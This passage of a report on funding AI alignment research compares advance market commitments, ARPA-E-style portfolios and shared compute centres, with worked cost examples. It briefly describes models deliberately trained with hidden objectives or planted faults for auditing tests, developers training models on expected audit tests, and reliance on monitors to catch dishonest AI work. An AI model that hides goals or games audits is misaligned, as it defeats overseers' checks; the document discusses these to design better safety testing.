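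In June 2026, Frontier Climate raised another $915 million, bringing its total to $1.8 billion. Anthropic joined as a buyer, so at least one leading AI company is willing to pay for a public good this way. Frontier Climate's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) explains that the money will go mainly to 10 to 15 large bets, with contracts lasting eight to ten years. Each deal must also have a plausible source of demand after the contract ends, such as a law that makes polluters pay for removal. Removing a billion tonnes a year would cost at least tens of billions of dollars, even at the prices Frontier Climate hopes for, and a few voluntary buyers can't pay that indefinitely.

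### What a buyer of alignment research could specify

Alignment research has no natural unit like carbon removal's tonne, so a buyer would have to invent one. Here are four candidates, with terms a contract might use.

| Product | What the supplier must deliver | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Safety audit | A report on a named model, covering an agreed list of risks | A second auditor, who repeats a sample of the tests |
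| Tool that finds planted faults | Correct answers on at least 16 of 20 secret test models | The team that planted the faults |
| Replicated experiment | Data from an agreed experiment that another team can repeat | The second team |
| Proof of a stated property | A complete proof that a computer can check | Proof-checking software |

**A safety audit** comes closest to a nearly finished product. Auditors exist, companies need new audits for every new model, and a buyer can count them. But it is much easier to confirm that an auditor ran the agreed tests than that the tests would have caught a serious fault, the same problem Running Tide's wood chips posed. An AI company can train its model on tests it expects, and an auditor who wants to be hired again may not search thoroughly. A buyer could reduce both risks by choosing the auditor itself and keeping some tests secret. Even then, a clean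 report covers one model at one time and is weak evidence about a stronger successor.

A tool for finding faults planted in a model would be easier to judge, because whoever planted them knows what they are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it. The team that failed could question the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data, so a contract would have to specify what access suppliers get.

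A worthless tool could pass such a test by luck. Suppose each of the 20 secret models has a 50 percent chance of containing a fault. A tool that guesses at random would get at least 16 right about 0.6 percent of the time, but if 100 such tools entered, the chance that at least one passed would be about 45 percent. The buyer would therefore have to limit the number of attempts or test every winner again on new models. Suppliers could also build tools that detect traces of the planting method instead of the fault, so the buyer should use several methods and reveal none of them in advance.

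Passing would not show that a stronger model was safe, because faults that arise naturally may look different from planted ones and a more capable model may hide them better. But the buyer could promise another payment each time a tool passed on a new generation of models. That would give the commitment a repeating unit to pay for, as with vaccine doses, and reward suppliers for keeping their tools up to date.

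A replicated experiment comes closest to what a demonstration project would produce. The buyer must pay the same amount whether or not the safety method works, or researchers will have a reason to find that it does. The buyer should also pay the team that repeats the experiment whether or not its results agree with the first team's. Suppliers could still game the contract by choosing easy experiments with predictable results, so the buyer would need to write the research questions.

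At frontier scale, full replication would raise the cost of a $200 million project to $400 million. The second team could save money by testing the finished models without training its own, but it would miss any mistake in the training. The result would apply directly only to models like those in the experiment. Once the buyer chooses the question and pays for any honest answer, an advance purchase is hardly different from a research grant paid at the end.

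**A proof of a stated property** is the easiest product to judge, because software can check every step and a supplier has almost no way to fake a valid proof. But a valid proof can still tell us almost nothing about safety if it proves the wrong property. For example, a model proven never to output certain words could express the same idea in other words. Buyers care about properties like "this model does not deceive its users", and nobody has written a formula that fully captures that.

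Unlike the other products, a theorem could cover future models as long as they met its assumptions. But a company might build its strongest models on a design that didn't meet them. A theorem is a distant product in the sense used by Kremer and colleagues, and the copayment would be a sensible safeguard because a theorem that no AI company will pay anything to use probably proves the wrong thing.

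AI systems are also making many proofs and experiments much cheaper, so a price that looks fair today could be ten times too high in two years. Frontier Climate's contracts partly address this problem by lowering the price automatically if the supplier sells to somebody else for less. An alignment buyer would have few other sales to compare, so a price that drops on a fixed schedule, like Charm's, would be more practical.

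### Who could afford to wait for payment

Researchers paid only on success would have to find the money for the work themselves. Suppose a planted-fault tool costs $20 million to develop, takes three years and has a 25 percent chance of passing. If investors want 15 percent a year, the promised payment must be at least

$20 million × 1.15³ ÷ 0.25 ≈ $122 million

The buyer's expected cost is a quarter of that, or about $30 million, compared with $20 million for a grant. For the extra $10 million, the buyer pays nothing if the work fails and doesn't have to guess which team is best. That could be worth it in a field so short of grantmakers, although somebody would still have to write the specification and run the tests.

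A university group or a small nonprofit usually can't raise $20 million on those terms. The companies that could are mostly AI developers and well-funded start-ups such as Goodfire. A commitment on its own would shut out many of the independent researchers whom donors want to support. Frontier Climate makes small payments in advance and then gives a large contract to those that succeed, an approach that would probably work better here too. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) likewise sees strong promise in advance commitments for medicine but argues that they need complementary support.

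The researchers' investors would also have to trust for several years that the buyer will pay. A buyer whose wealth is in AI shares would therefore need to start by moving the promised money into safer assets in a separate account.

### Proposals so far, and audits required by law

Public proposals to apply this idea to AI safety are at a very early stage. In a comment on Pinsent's article, reproduced with the forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a reader mentions a group considering an advance commitment for "AI safety credits" and invites others to help. The reader doesn't define a credit, which is the hard part.

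Prizes have a longer record in alignment research. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, held a contest for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows, even when a false answer would look better to its trainers. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for ideas the organisers judged promising, but nobody solved the problem. Relying on the organisers' judgement suits early theory, where nobody can write a precise specification, but investors are unlikely to invest $20 million in a team whose reward depends on it.

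Governments can create demand for audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the first US state law to require large frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. An audit firm can hire staff in 2027 because it knows that some developers will have to buy audits. Frontier Climate now looks for this kind of lasting demand before it signs a contract.

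The market will be small at first. If the law covered ten developers and each paid $2 million a year, the market would be worth $20 million a year. The developers will also want the cheapest audits that satisfy the law, and have no reason to pay for harder tests that might embarrass them. A donor could pay for those tests through a commitment modelled on the vaccine one. The donor might promise $500,000 on top of the normal fee for each of the first 30 audits that included secret planted-fault tests, or $15 million in total. In return, the auditors would agree to train enough staff and to keep offering the harder test at a capped price afterwards.

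That would give the planted-fault tool its first paying users, and regulators could later make the test compulsory if it proved useful. This approach would not help fund a frontier-scale training experiment, because no audit law requires a company to test whether training its model differently would have been safer.

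## ARPA-E and portfolios built to accept failure

When a buyer pays only for success, researchers bear the cost of failure. A failure-tolerant portfolio shifts that cost to the funder, who pays for many projects in advance. The best-known example in energy is the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy. Its projects are much smaller than demonstration plants and begin at an earlier stage, and it expects many of them to fail.

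### How ARPA-E works

Congress created ARPA-E in 2007, modeling it on the military research agency DARPA. ARPA-E began work in 2009 with $15 million, followed by $400 million from the stimulus law, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026). It has since put more than $4.2 billion into over 1,700 projects, or about $2.5 million each on average, as Hiar reports in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (2026).

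President Trump has repeatedly tried to close or shrink ARPA-E. A budget table from the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) shows a request for $200 million for 2026, but Congress provided $350 million. That was still a 24 percent cut, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding*. The agency continues to start new programmes, including FASTER, which launched on 2 December 2026 and aims to speed up funding decisions for exploratory research (Patel, *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*, 2026).

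The most important people at ARPA-E are its programme directors, who are scientists and engineers serving three-year terms. A director chooses a technical problem, invites proposals, recommends which ones to fund and manages the winning projects. Nobody can make a long career of the job, so directors have little reason to build a record of safe choices.

Outside experts score each full proposal, but a director can overrule them. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), by the National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government, found that 49 percent of the projects ARPA-E funded would have been rejected if it had simply followed the scores. When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about.

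Every quarter the director rates each project green, yellow or red. Red means the team has missed a major milestone and may not recover. A red project had about a one in three chance of a better rating in the next quarter, so stopping projects at their first red would have ended many that later improved. But some of the improvement may have come from easier milestones, because directors also rewrite milestones. At least 45 percent of projects had one added or removed.

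ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6 percent. The share is 11 percent if measured against the 234 completed projects that the National Academies also report. Either share is low for an agency with a reputation for stopping weak projects. The average project received an extra $0.2 million and six more months. ARPA-E usually responds to trouble by changing the plan, and stops a project only when the director sees no way to rescue it.

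### Whether the projects paid off

By 2017 about a quarter of ARPA-E's projects had attracted further funding and 13 percent had produced patents, according to Research Professional News. Those numbers are hard to interpret unless we know how similar projects did without the agency's money.

Goldstein and colleagues (2020) compared 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 with 1,262 other clean-technology start-ups of the same age, including rejected ARPA-E applicants and companies with grants from another DOE office. The ARPA-E companies filed patents at about twice the expected rate. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the other companies. The business measures were venture capital raised, survival, and sale or stock-market listing.

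With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If 20 percent of ordinary start-ups were acquired or went public, about five out of 25 would do so on average, and anything from three to seven would be unremarkable. If the agency's support raised the rate to 30 percent, the average would be seven or eight, which is hard to tell from luck.

Critics also objected to the study's choice of companies. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) reports that the study left out start-ups that grew from ARPA-E's university projects, such as the battery company QuantumScape, which was about to go public at a valuation of $3.3 billion. Goldstein replied that a fair comparison required companies that already existed at the time of the award. That is a good reason for the design, but a portfolio that depends on a few big winners can look ordinary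 if the sample leaves them out.

David Danielson, ARPA-E's first programme director, preferred to count companies worth over $1 billion. He found three, together worth $8.5 billion, about 2.5 times everything ARPA-E had spent. But taxpayers didn't own those companies, just as they didn't own Tesla. One of the three, Ginkgo Bioworks, had lost more than 95 percent of its peak market value by 2024. Danielson's employer had also invested in ten ARPA-E start-ups.

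ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017) found that the agency's companies raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups, a more favourable result than Goldstein's. ITIF supports ARPA-E and was arguing against the agency's closure at the time. Both results are consistent with the agency picking promising companies and helping them somewhat.

A second National Academies evaluation, published in August 2026, is strongly positive. *US companies are on the cusp of big climate solutions* (Bittle, 2026) gives its main totals as more than $20 billion in additional funding and over 1,400 patents. In about 40 percent of cases, other companies followed an ARPA-E grantee into the same technology, which is close to what a funder of public knowledge wants. The evaluation also compares winners with rejected applicants, but ARPA-E tries to choose the better proposals, so some of the winners' advantage would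 exist without the money.

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) provides more direct evidence on directors' discretion. In the study, projects chosen despite low scores did as well on short-term measures as those with high scores. Directors could back unusual ideas without visibly worse short-term results. Nobody yet knows whether those ideas produce more big successes, which is the main argument for choosing them. Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

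### Grants just above and below the line

The economist Sabrina Howell found a better way to separate a grant's effect from the funder's skill at choosing. She studied a different DOE programme, for small businesses, which ranks its applicants and funds those above a cut-off. Companies just above and just below the cut-off are probably much alike, except that only those above it get the money. Her data, which she also presented to the National Academies, cover applications from 1995 to 2013.

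Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) reports that a first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), puts the increase at 10 to 19 percent. On those figures, 100 grants would cost $15 million and lead about nine more companies to raise venture capital, at a cost of about $1.7 million in grants per additional company. The grants also increased patents and revenue, and helped most where companies were short of money.

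Companies that won a first grant could apply for a second, of about $1 million. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's own summary of this research, reports that the larger grants had almost no effect beyond a small increase in patents. Nearly 40 percent of first-round winners never applied for one, and many of those had already found venture capital. The rules for the second grant required companies to keep their original business strategy and capped investor ownership, which probably put off some of the best candidates.

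This is the strongest evidence that small early grants can cause progress instead of just rewarding it. It applies to companies near the cut-off in a programme with ordinary reviewers, so it doesn't show that ARPA-E's methods work. But it suggests that an alignment funder should make many small first grants and let researchers change direction before the second.

### Why researchers avoid risky ideas

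Ending projects early saves money, but researchers who expect it may stop proposing anything risky. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models this problem as a worker's choice between using a familiar method and exploring a new one.

Suppose a researcher has a three-year grant and can achieve one success a year. The familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30 percent chance of being good, in which case it succeeds every year. Otherwise it never works, and after a failed first year the researcher goes back to the familiar method. The expected number of successes from trying the new method is

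0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.6

compared with 1.5 for staying with the familiar one. If the funder ends every grant that fails in its first year, the order reverses.

| Funder's rule | Expected successes with the new method | Expected successes with the familiar method |
|---|---|---|
| The grant continues after a failed first year | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| The grant ends after a failed first year | 0.9 | 1.0 |

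The strict rule makes the familiar method the better choice for the researcher, and the funder never finds out whether the new one works.

Manso's best contract for exploration pays more for a failure followed by a success than for a success followed by a failure, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Incentives for Innovation* (2008). In the example, a researcher who tries the new method can't succeed in the first year and fail in the second, so anyone with that record must not have tried it. Two failures in a row are more common among those who explore (35 percent) than among those who don't (25 percent), so they may deserve more pay.

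Tolerating failure would, on its own, also reward researchers who do nothing. Manso's contract prevents this by paying well for long-run success and giving prompt feedback. In a laboratory experiment by Florian Ederer and Manso, participants ran a simulated lemonade stand. Those paid only for profits in the second half explored more and were more likely to find a good strategy than those paid a fixed wage or a share of profits throughout.

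Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect among working scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They followed 73 biologists and medical researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute funds people instead of specific projects. It supports them for five years at a time, treats the first review leniently and reduces the money gradually if it doesn't renew. The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on ordinary government grants, which are shorter and tied to planned results.

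The Howard Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work. Manso's theory predicts this increase in both hits and flops. But the institute also gave its scientists more money and may have spotted promise that their earlier records didn't show, so longer and more forgiving terms may explain only part of the difference.

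### Clean-tech venture capital

Venture capital firms also expect most of their investments to fail, and many still lost heavily on clean energy. Benjamin Gaddy, Varun Sivaram and Francis O'Sullivan calculated in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2016) that they put over $25 billion into clean-technology start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half of it. ITIF's *Collaboration between start-ups and federal agencies* (2020) says that investors hadn't allowed for the start-ups' special difficulties.

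One difficulty was time. Arun Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, told Physics Today that software investors can make six times their money in five years, which is about 43 percent a year. A new battery or solar material might take 15 years to reach a large market, and would have to return 216 times the original investment to match that rate. A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money after about ten years, so it may have to sell a battery or solar company before anyone knows whether its technology works.

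The companies also depended on some of the same conditions. Many solar start-ups, including Solyndra, needed silicon to stay expensive, and other companies needed high natural gas prices or a national price on carbon. Silicon and gas both became cheap, and the Senate dropped the carbon bill in 2010. A fund that owned 20 clean-energy companies could therefore be making only two or three separate bets.

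### The arithmetic of shared assumptions

Suppose a funder backs 20 projects that each have a 10 percent chance of success. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Now suppose that all 20 projects rely on one assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being false. If it is false, they all fail. If it is true, each has a 20 percent chance. The average is still two successes, but the chance of at least one is

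0.5 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) ≈ 49%

Adding more projects of the same kind cannot raise it above 50 percent. Dividing the 20 projects among different assumptions helps much more, even if each assumption is just as doubtful.

| 20 projects, each with a 10% chance overall | Average successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2 | 88% |
| Four groups of five, each with its own assumption | 2 | 81% |
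| Two groups of ten, each with its own assumption | 2 | 69% |
| One group with a single shared assumption | 2 | 49% |

Ten projects that all depend on the same assumption have a 45 percent chance of producing at least one success. Adding ten more that depend on it raises that chance by only 4 percentage points, while adding ten that depend on a different assumption raises it by 24. A funder choosing the second ten should therefore accept somewhat weaker proposals if they would fail for different reasons than the first ten.

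DOE's demonstration office had a written plan for this risk. The Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations' *OCED Investment Risk Approach* (2025) declares a "clear appetite" for risk in individual projects, which the office would limit through its usual phased payments and cost shares. The office also planned to track how much its whole portfolio depended on the same companies, technologies and places, and to use the results when choosing new projects.

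The statement gives no acceptable number of failures and no maximum loss. Without these limits, critics can treat any failed plant as proof of bad management, as happened with Solyndra. A funder of alignment research could announce at the start that it expects, for example, 15 of its 20 projects to produce nothing useful. Such an announcement would not have saved the demonstration office, though, because a new administration began cancelling its projects four months after the statement appeared.

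### When an alignment project has failed

An alignment project that disproves its idea can still be worth the money, because other researchers can then stop pursuing that idea. How much they learn depends on the quality of the test. Suppose a funder thinks a safety method has a 50 percent chance of working on large models. In a strong experiment, a working method would pass 90 percent of the time and a useless one 10 percent of the time. If the method fails that test, the chance that it works falls to 10 percent. If a working method would pass only 30 percent of the time, and a useless one still 10 percent, a failure would lower the chance only to 44 percent.

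A funder can ask for this calculation before paying, and can then judge the project by whether it answered its question.

| Result | What other researchers gain | Did the project fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The method works on larger models | A reason for a bigger test | No |
| A strong test shows that it doesn't work | A reason to stop pursuing it | No |
| The test was too weak to tell | Almost nothing | Yes |
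| The team gets a clear answer but keeps it private | Nothing | Yes, for a public funder |

Publishing the second kind of result takes deliberate effort. According to Lowry (2026), in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, the 2026 evaluation of ARPA-E came after 17 years and more than 1,700 projects, and it still advised the agency to explain better what it learned from projects that missed their milestones.

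### Stopping projects without a market

ARPA-E stops or changes most projects long before customers could judge them, so the lack of a market is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Its directors rely on technical milestones and their own judgement, and an alignment funder could do the same. For a method meant to reduce deception, a milestone might be that a separate team can reproduce the effect on a model ten times larger, using tests the developers haven't seen.

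The savings depend on how good those judgements are. Suppose 20 projects cost $9 million each, and two of them would succeed. Funding them all costs $180 million, or $90 million per success. A funder could instead give each project $1 million, review them, and pay the remaining $8 million only to the best five, for a total of $60 million. If the review has a 70 percent chance of keeping each project that would succeed, the funder gets an average of 1.4 successes, at about $43 million each. If the review picks at random, that chance falls to 25 percent, and the cost rises to $120 million per success. In this example, early stopping lowers the cost per success only if the review keeps more than a third of the projects that would succeed.

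Such reviews need skilled people, and alignment research has few full-time grantmakers. ARPA-E attracts experts by giving them a large budget for a short period, often enough for around 20 projects. A three-year post might likewise appeal to an AI researcher who doesn't want to give up research for good. But many would come from the leading AI companies and expect to go back, so the funder would have to keep them away from decisions that affect a past or likely future employer. The mix of people hired can also change over time, and Lowry reports that ARPA-E now takes more people late in their careers and from national laboratories, and fewer with experience only in industry.

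A funder can stop projects early and still follow Manso's advice to tolerate early failure. In the worked example, the researcher drops the new method after one bad year but keeps the grant. An alignment funder could do the same by promising a team five years of salaries and reviewing its experiments every few months. Team members could then report that an idea had failed without losing their jobs. The Alignment Project's grants typically pay for one planned project, so they offer less protection.

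A portfolio works best when each experiment is cheap. Twenty projects at $200 million each would cost $4 billion, nearly as much as ARPA-E has spent in its history. A funder could use a portfolio to find one or two ideas worth testing at frontier scale, but each of those tests would be a large single bet.

### What current alignment research takes for granted

Nobody has measured how likely the main lines of alignment research are to fail together. Some of their assumptions are easy to identify, however.

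| Research | What must be true for it to help |
|---|---|
| Safety training tested on small models | The effect carries over to the strongest models |
| AI agents that do alignment research | People or monitoring software can catch bad and dishonest work |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | The text reflects how the model actually reaches its answer |
| Studying a model's inner workings | People can identify what the important parts do |
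| Mathematical guarantees | Someone can define the right property, and companies build systems that the proof covers |

These assumptions are fairly different, so the field is more diversified than 20 versions of one idea would be. But the first four lines of research all work on today's kind of model, and could lose much of their value together if the most dangerous systems turned out to have a different design. The experts who told Trout they doubted refinements of current methods had a similar worry.

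The growing use of AI agents may also cause projects that look separate to fail for the same reason. Resolution wants agents to do much of its theoretical work, and Anthropic has used them to develop training methods. If both relied on models with the same blind spot, it could lead to errors in both a proof and an experiment. Computer-checked proofs would catch a faulty step in an argument but not a bad choice of what to prove.

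A funder could ask every applicant to name the assumption most likely to make the project fail, then add up how much of its funding depends on each one. It could then pay for a direct test of the most common assumption before funding more projects that rely on it. Open calls may help it find projects that rely on other assumptions. In a study of US Air Force grants, Howell and co-authors found that companies free to propose any technology were more likely to produce something the military adopted, while grants for narrowly specified topics had no measurable effect.

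## Shared computers for researchers outside the companies

Most alignment research leaves nothing to sell, but the owner of a computing centre can rent out the time that researchers don't use, and the chips keep some value even if every experiment fails. Computing centres are expensive to build, but they are the part of alignment research most like a power plant, and so the part that a bank might help to finance. A power plant can run for forty years, though, while AI chips can lose most of their value in four or five, so whoever builds a centre has to keep finding money for new chips.

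### Empire AI

New York State and its universities buy computers together through the Empire AI consortium, which Governor Kathy Hochul announced in January 2024 with about $400 million in funding. The state was to provide $275 million, and universities and donors, including the Simons Foundation, were to provide the rest. In 2025 the state added $90 million and other partners contributed more, which raised the total to over $500 million. Three more institutions joined that year, for a total of ten members.

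The first machine, Alpha, began running at the University at Buffalo in late 2024 with about 100 NVIDIA H100 chips. The second, Beta, was designed with 288 of the newer Blackwell chips. These machines look small for half a billion dollars because the budget also has to cover a permanent building and later generations of chips.

Researchers get access through a member institution, so an independent alignment group would need a collaborator at one. This restriction helps explain why the members were willing to share the bill. Research results are a public good, but the owners of a computer can keep out anyone who hasn't paid. Free-riding is therefore a much smaller obstacle to buying a shared machine than to paying for the research done on it.

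### The National AI Research Resource

In 2023, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource to serve the whole United States and estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024, without a budget on that scale. The pilot combines time on government supercomputers with contributions from companies, including $30 million from NVIDIA and $20 million from Microsoft, mostly as computing and software.

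American researchers and teachers apply with a short proposal and pay nothing. The first call favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI, so some alignment research fits the rules well. But by the summer of 2025 the pilot had divided its resources among more than 400 research teams. An equal share of the $50 million from NVIDIA and Microsoft would have given each team less than $125,000 of computing, which is useful for small models but far too little for a large training run.

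NSF began looking for a permanent operator in 2025 and offered up to $35 million over five years. At $7 million a year, that pays for coordination and user support but not computers, so the pilot still depends on agencies and companies continuing to lend their machines.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's plan is the only one of the three that approaches the scale of the leading companies. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to raise €20 billion for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest. The formal competition was delayed from 2025 to 2026. EU governments adopted the legal rules for it in January 2026, but none of the gigafactories is running yet.

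The EU can pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the countries taking part must at least match its share. In return, the public side gets machine time in proportion to its contribution. If the equipment costs €4 billion and both public shares are 17 percent, the money divides like this:

| Who pays | Contribution | Share of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €680 million | 17% |
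| National governments | €680 million | 17% |
| Private investors | €2.64 billion | 66% |

Public users would then have the equivalent of 34,000 chips. A tenth of that would give alignment research 3,400 chips all year, many times what Empire AI has installed. But start-ups, industry and scientists in every other field will want the same computing time, and the plan reserves none of it for alignment.

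The private share also needs paying customers. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that computing infrastructure in poorer countries should start with grants and patient public loans, because early projects offer investors little. Blended finance may become possible later, when projects have clear milestones and perhaps some revenue. Europe has far more potential customers, so it may attract investors from the start. But a gigafactory without signed customers could fail the way Ørsted's fuel plant did.

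### NVIDIA's pledge to Britain

In a press release carried by Targeted News Service on 13 October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced "a compute donation valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The researchers will receive no cash, although some reports called the donation an investment. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026), NVIDIA will provide $50 million of computing capacity a year through cloud companies with machines in Britain.

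*NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (webindia123, 2026) reports that most of the investment is for the wider research community. An undisclosed part will go to Imperial College London and two laboratories, BOLD (led by Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). The British government had already promised those two laboratories up to £60 million over six years.

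NVIDIA has not yet chosen the cloud companies or settled commercial terms, and Dina (2026) warned in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that "nothing is agreed yet". A week later, Imperial had not said which projects or departments would benefit, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026).

The pledge has a yearly schedule, which OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team lacked. But it is stated in dollars rather than chip-hours, so the amount of computing it provides depends on the price NVIDIA uses. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $50 million pays for about 2,300 chips running all year, or half as many at $5. A contract that stated the type of chip and the number of chip-hours would make the amount clear.

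It is also unclear how much of the work will be alignment research. BOLD studies how AI systems can learn and adapt, and SOFAIR is developing new open-source designs for AI, so both could easily produce research that also makes AI much more capable. Some of the planned testing will use NVIDIA's own security products, OpenShell and Sentry. NVIDIA says the donated computing is only for safety and security. Outsiders could check this if there were a published list of projects and the computing hours each one used.

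### The gap in size

Anthropic has recently been spending about $109 million a day on computing and infrastructure. The last column of the table shows how long each sum would last at that rate, with euros converted at $1.15.

| Arrangement | Sum | Who pays | Time at Anthropic's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's British pledge | $250 million over five years | NVIDIA | 2 days |
| Empire AI | Over $500 million over several years | State, universities, donors | 5 days |
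| National AI Research Resource, as proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | Federal government | 24 days |
| Gigafactories | €20 billion, planned | EU, governments, investors | 7 months |

This comparison is a little unfair, because most of Anthropic's computing serves customers or advances its products. But by the earlier estimate, a year of NVIDIA's donation would still cover only 10 to 15 days of Anthropic's safety research.

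Shared centres are still large by academic standards. A university team that normally has eight chips could do very different work with 500, such as repeating a company's published experiment on a mid-sized model. The centres' capacity falls between that of a university lab's own machines and frontier scale. Researchers who scale up their experiments gradually need this middle range for the second and third steps.

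### Borrowing against chips

Cloud companies have already shown that lenders will accept AI chips as security. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, borrowed $2.3 billion against its NVIDIA chips in 2023 and arranged another $7.5 billion in 2024. Such a loan typically works as follows:

1. The cloud company sets up a separate company that owns the chips and the contracts with customers.
2. Customers' payments go into an account that the lender controls.
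3. The account pays the running costs and the loan first, and the owner gets what is left.
4. If the borrower defaults, the lender can take over the chips and the contracts.

A lender usually cares more about the centre's customer contracts than its chips, because chip prices may fall just as customers leave. It wants customers who are able to pay and committed for most of the loan's life, and expected income that exceeds the loan payments by some margin. It also wants proof that the centre has a building and electricity, since chips earn nothing in a warehouse.

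A donor could make a research centre's income safer by promising to buy its unsold computer hours and give them to alignment researchers. AIwire (2025) reports a similar arrangement in which NVIDIA agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032, under a contract worth $6.3 billion. The donor would pay nothing if customers bought all the hours. But unsold hours would be most common in an AI crash, when a donor with AI shares would be least able to pay.

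Estimates of how fast chips lose value differ widely. Chips can keep working for many years, but newer ones do more with the same electricity, so customers pay less for old ones. In 2025 Amazon cut the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that the true figure was two to three years. The price of renting an H100 fell from around $8 an hour in 2023 to roughly $2 or $3 in 2025, although a shortage of chips can push prices up again.

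For that reason, a lender usually wants most of its money back within four or five years, whereas a solar farm's owner can spread repayment over twenty.

### A cluster that pays half its own way

Suppose a research organisation buys a $200 million cluster, a large group of chips connected to work as one machine. Researchers use half of the time, and customers rent the other half for $40 million a year. Running the whole cluster costs $15 million, which leaves $25 million a year to repay a loan. After four years the organisation sells the machine for $30 million. At 10 percent interest, it can borrow the value of those payments in today's money:

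$25 million × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴) + $30 million/1.1⁴ ≈ $100 million

The next table tracks the loan, assuming the chips lose 38 percent of their remaining value each year and so fall from $200 million to $30 million in four years.

| End of year | Still owed | Resale value of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 million | $200 million |
| 1 | $85 million | $124 million |
| 2 | $68 million | $77 million |
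| 3 | $50 million | $48 million |
| 4, before the sale | $30 million | $30 million |

A careful lender would offer less than $100 million, because by the end of the third year the chips are worth slightly less than the debt and there is no margin if a customer leaves. If the lender requires income of 1.3 times the loan payments and counts on only half the resale price, it will lend about $71 million. A guarantee or money that absorbs the first losses could increase the loan, but a donor would then carry the extra risk.

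Even with the full $100 million loan, grants have to cover the other $100 million of the cluster's cost and all of the research. If the research team costs $20 million a year, it adds $80 million over four years, so the organisation needs $180 million in grants.

The loan adds less than it seems to, because it pays for the half of the machine that customers use. A donor could instead buy a cluster half the size and give researchers all of it. On the same figures, that would cost about $114 million in today's money, including running costs and subtracting resale value. The larger machine is somewhat cheaper for the donor because customers pay to run it. More usefully, it lets researchers run one experiment on all the chips for a few weeks at a time, if the customers' contracts allow it.

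### Owning machines or buying time

The organisation could instead rent its half of the time from a cloud company at the same $40 million a year. Whether renting is cheaper than owning depends mainly on how rental prices change. In the second column below, the rent for half the cluster falls by $5 million each year, from $40 million to $25 million, and the cluster's resale price stays at $30 million.

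| Cost to donors of half the cluster's time for four years | Rents stay level | Rents fall |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the cluster with the largest possible loan | $100 million | $122 million |
| Rent the time | $127 million | $105 million |

When prices fall, an owner earns less from its customers and could have bought its own machine time more cheaply. A renter pays the lower price. Renting also suits a team whose needs vary. If the researchers used only half of their planned hours, a renter's bill would halve, while an owner would have to find more customers for the unused hours.

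Whoever owns the computers can decide who gets access, keep sensitive work on separate machines and refuse to give up computing time when a richer customer wants it. The owner can also promise a team the same machine for four years. For steady research on small and mid-sized models, these advantages may be worth paying extra for.

A single very large experiment could take too long on the cluster. At these prices, the whole cluster's time is worth $80 million a year, so a training run that uses $200 million of computing would occupy it for two and a half years. The model being studied might be obsolete by then. Renting ten times as many chips would finish the run in three months, but cloud companies prefer long contracts, and a block that large may not be available. A government with a share in a gigafactory could reserve that many chips if it was willing to make the other users wait.

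An owner also needs a plan for replacing the chips. Velasco and colleagues compared nine international funds, including Gavi and the Green Climate Fund, and recommend raising new money every three to five years, which happens to match the life of the chips. They also suggest keeping a reserve that covers twelve months of planned spending and capping any one contributor's share of the votes at 20 percent. Nobody has tested these hypotheses on AI funding, but a year's reserve would have helped the companies whose American energy grants were suddenly cancelled, and the cap would stop a dominant sponsor such as NVIDIA from choosing the research.

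### Access to the strongest models

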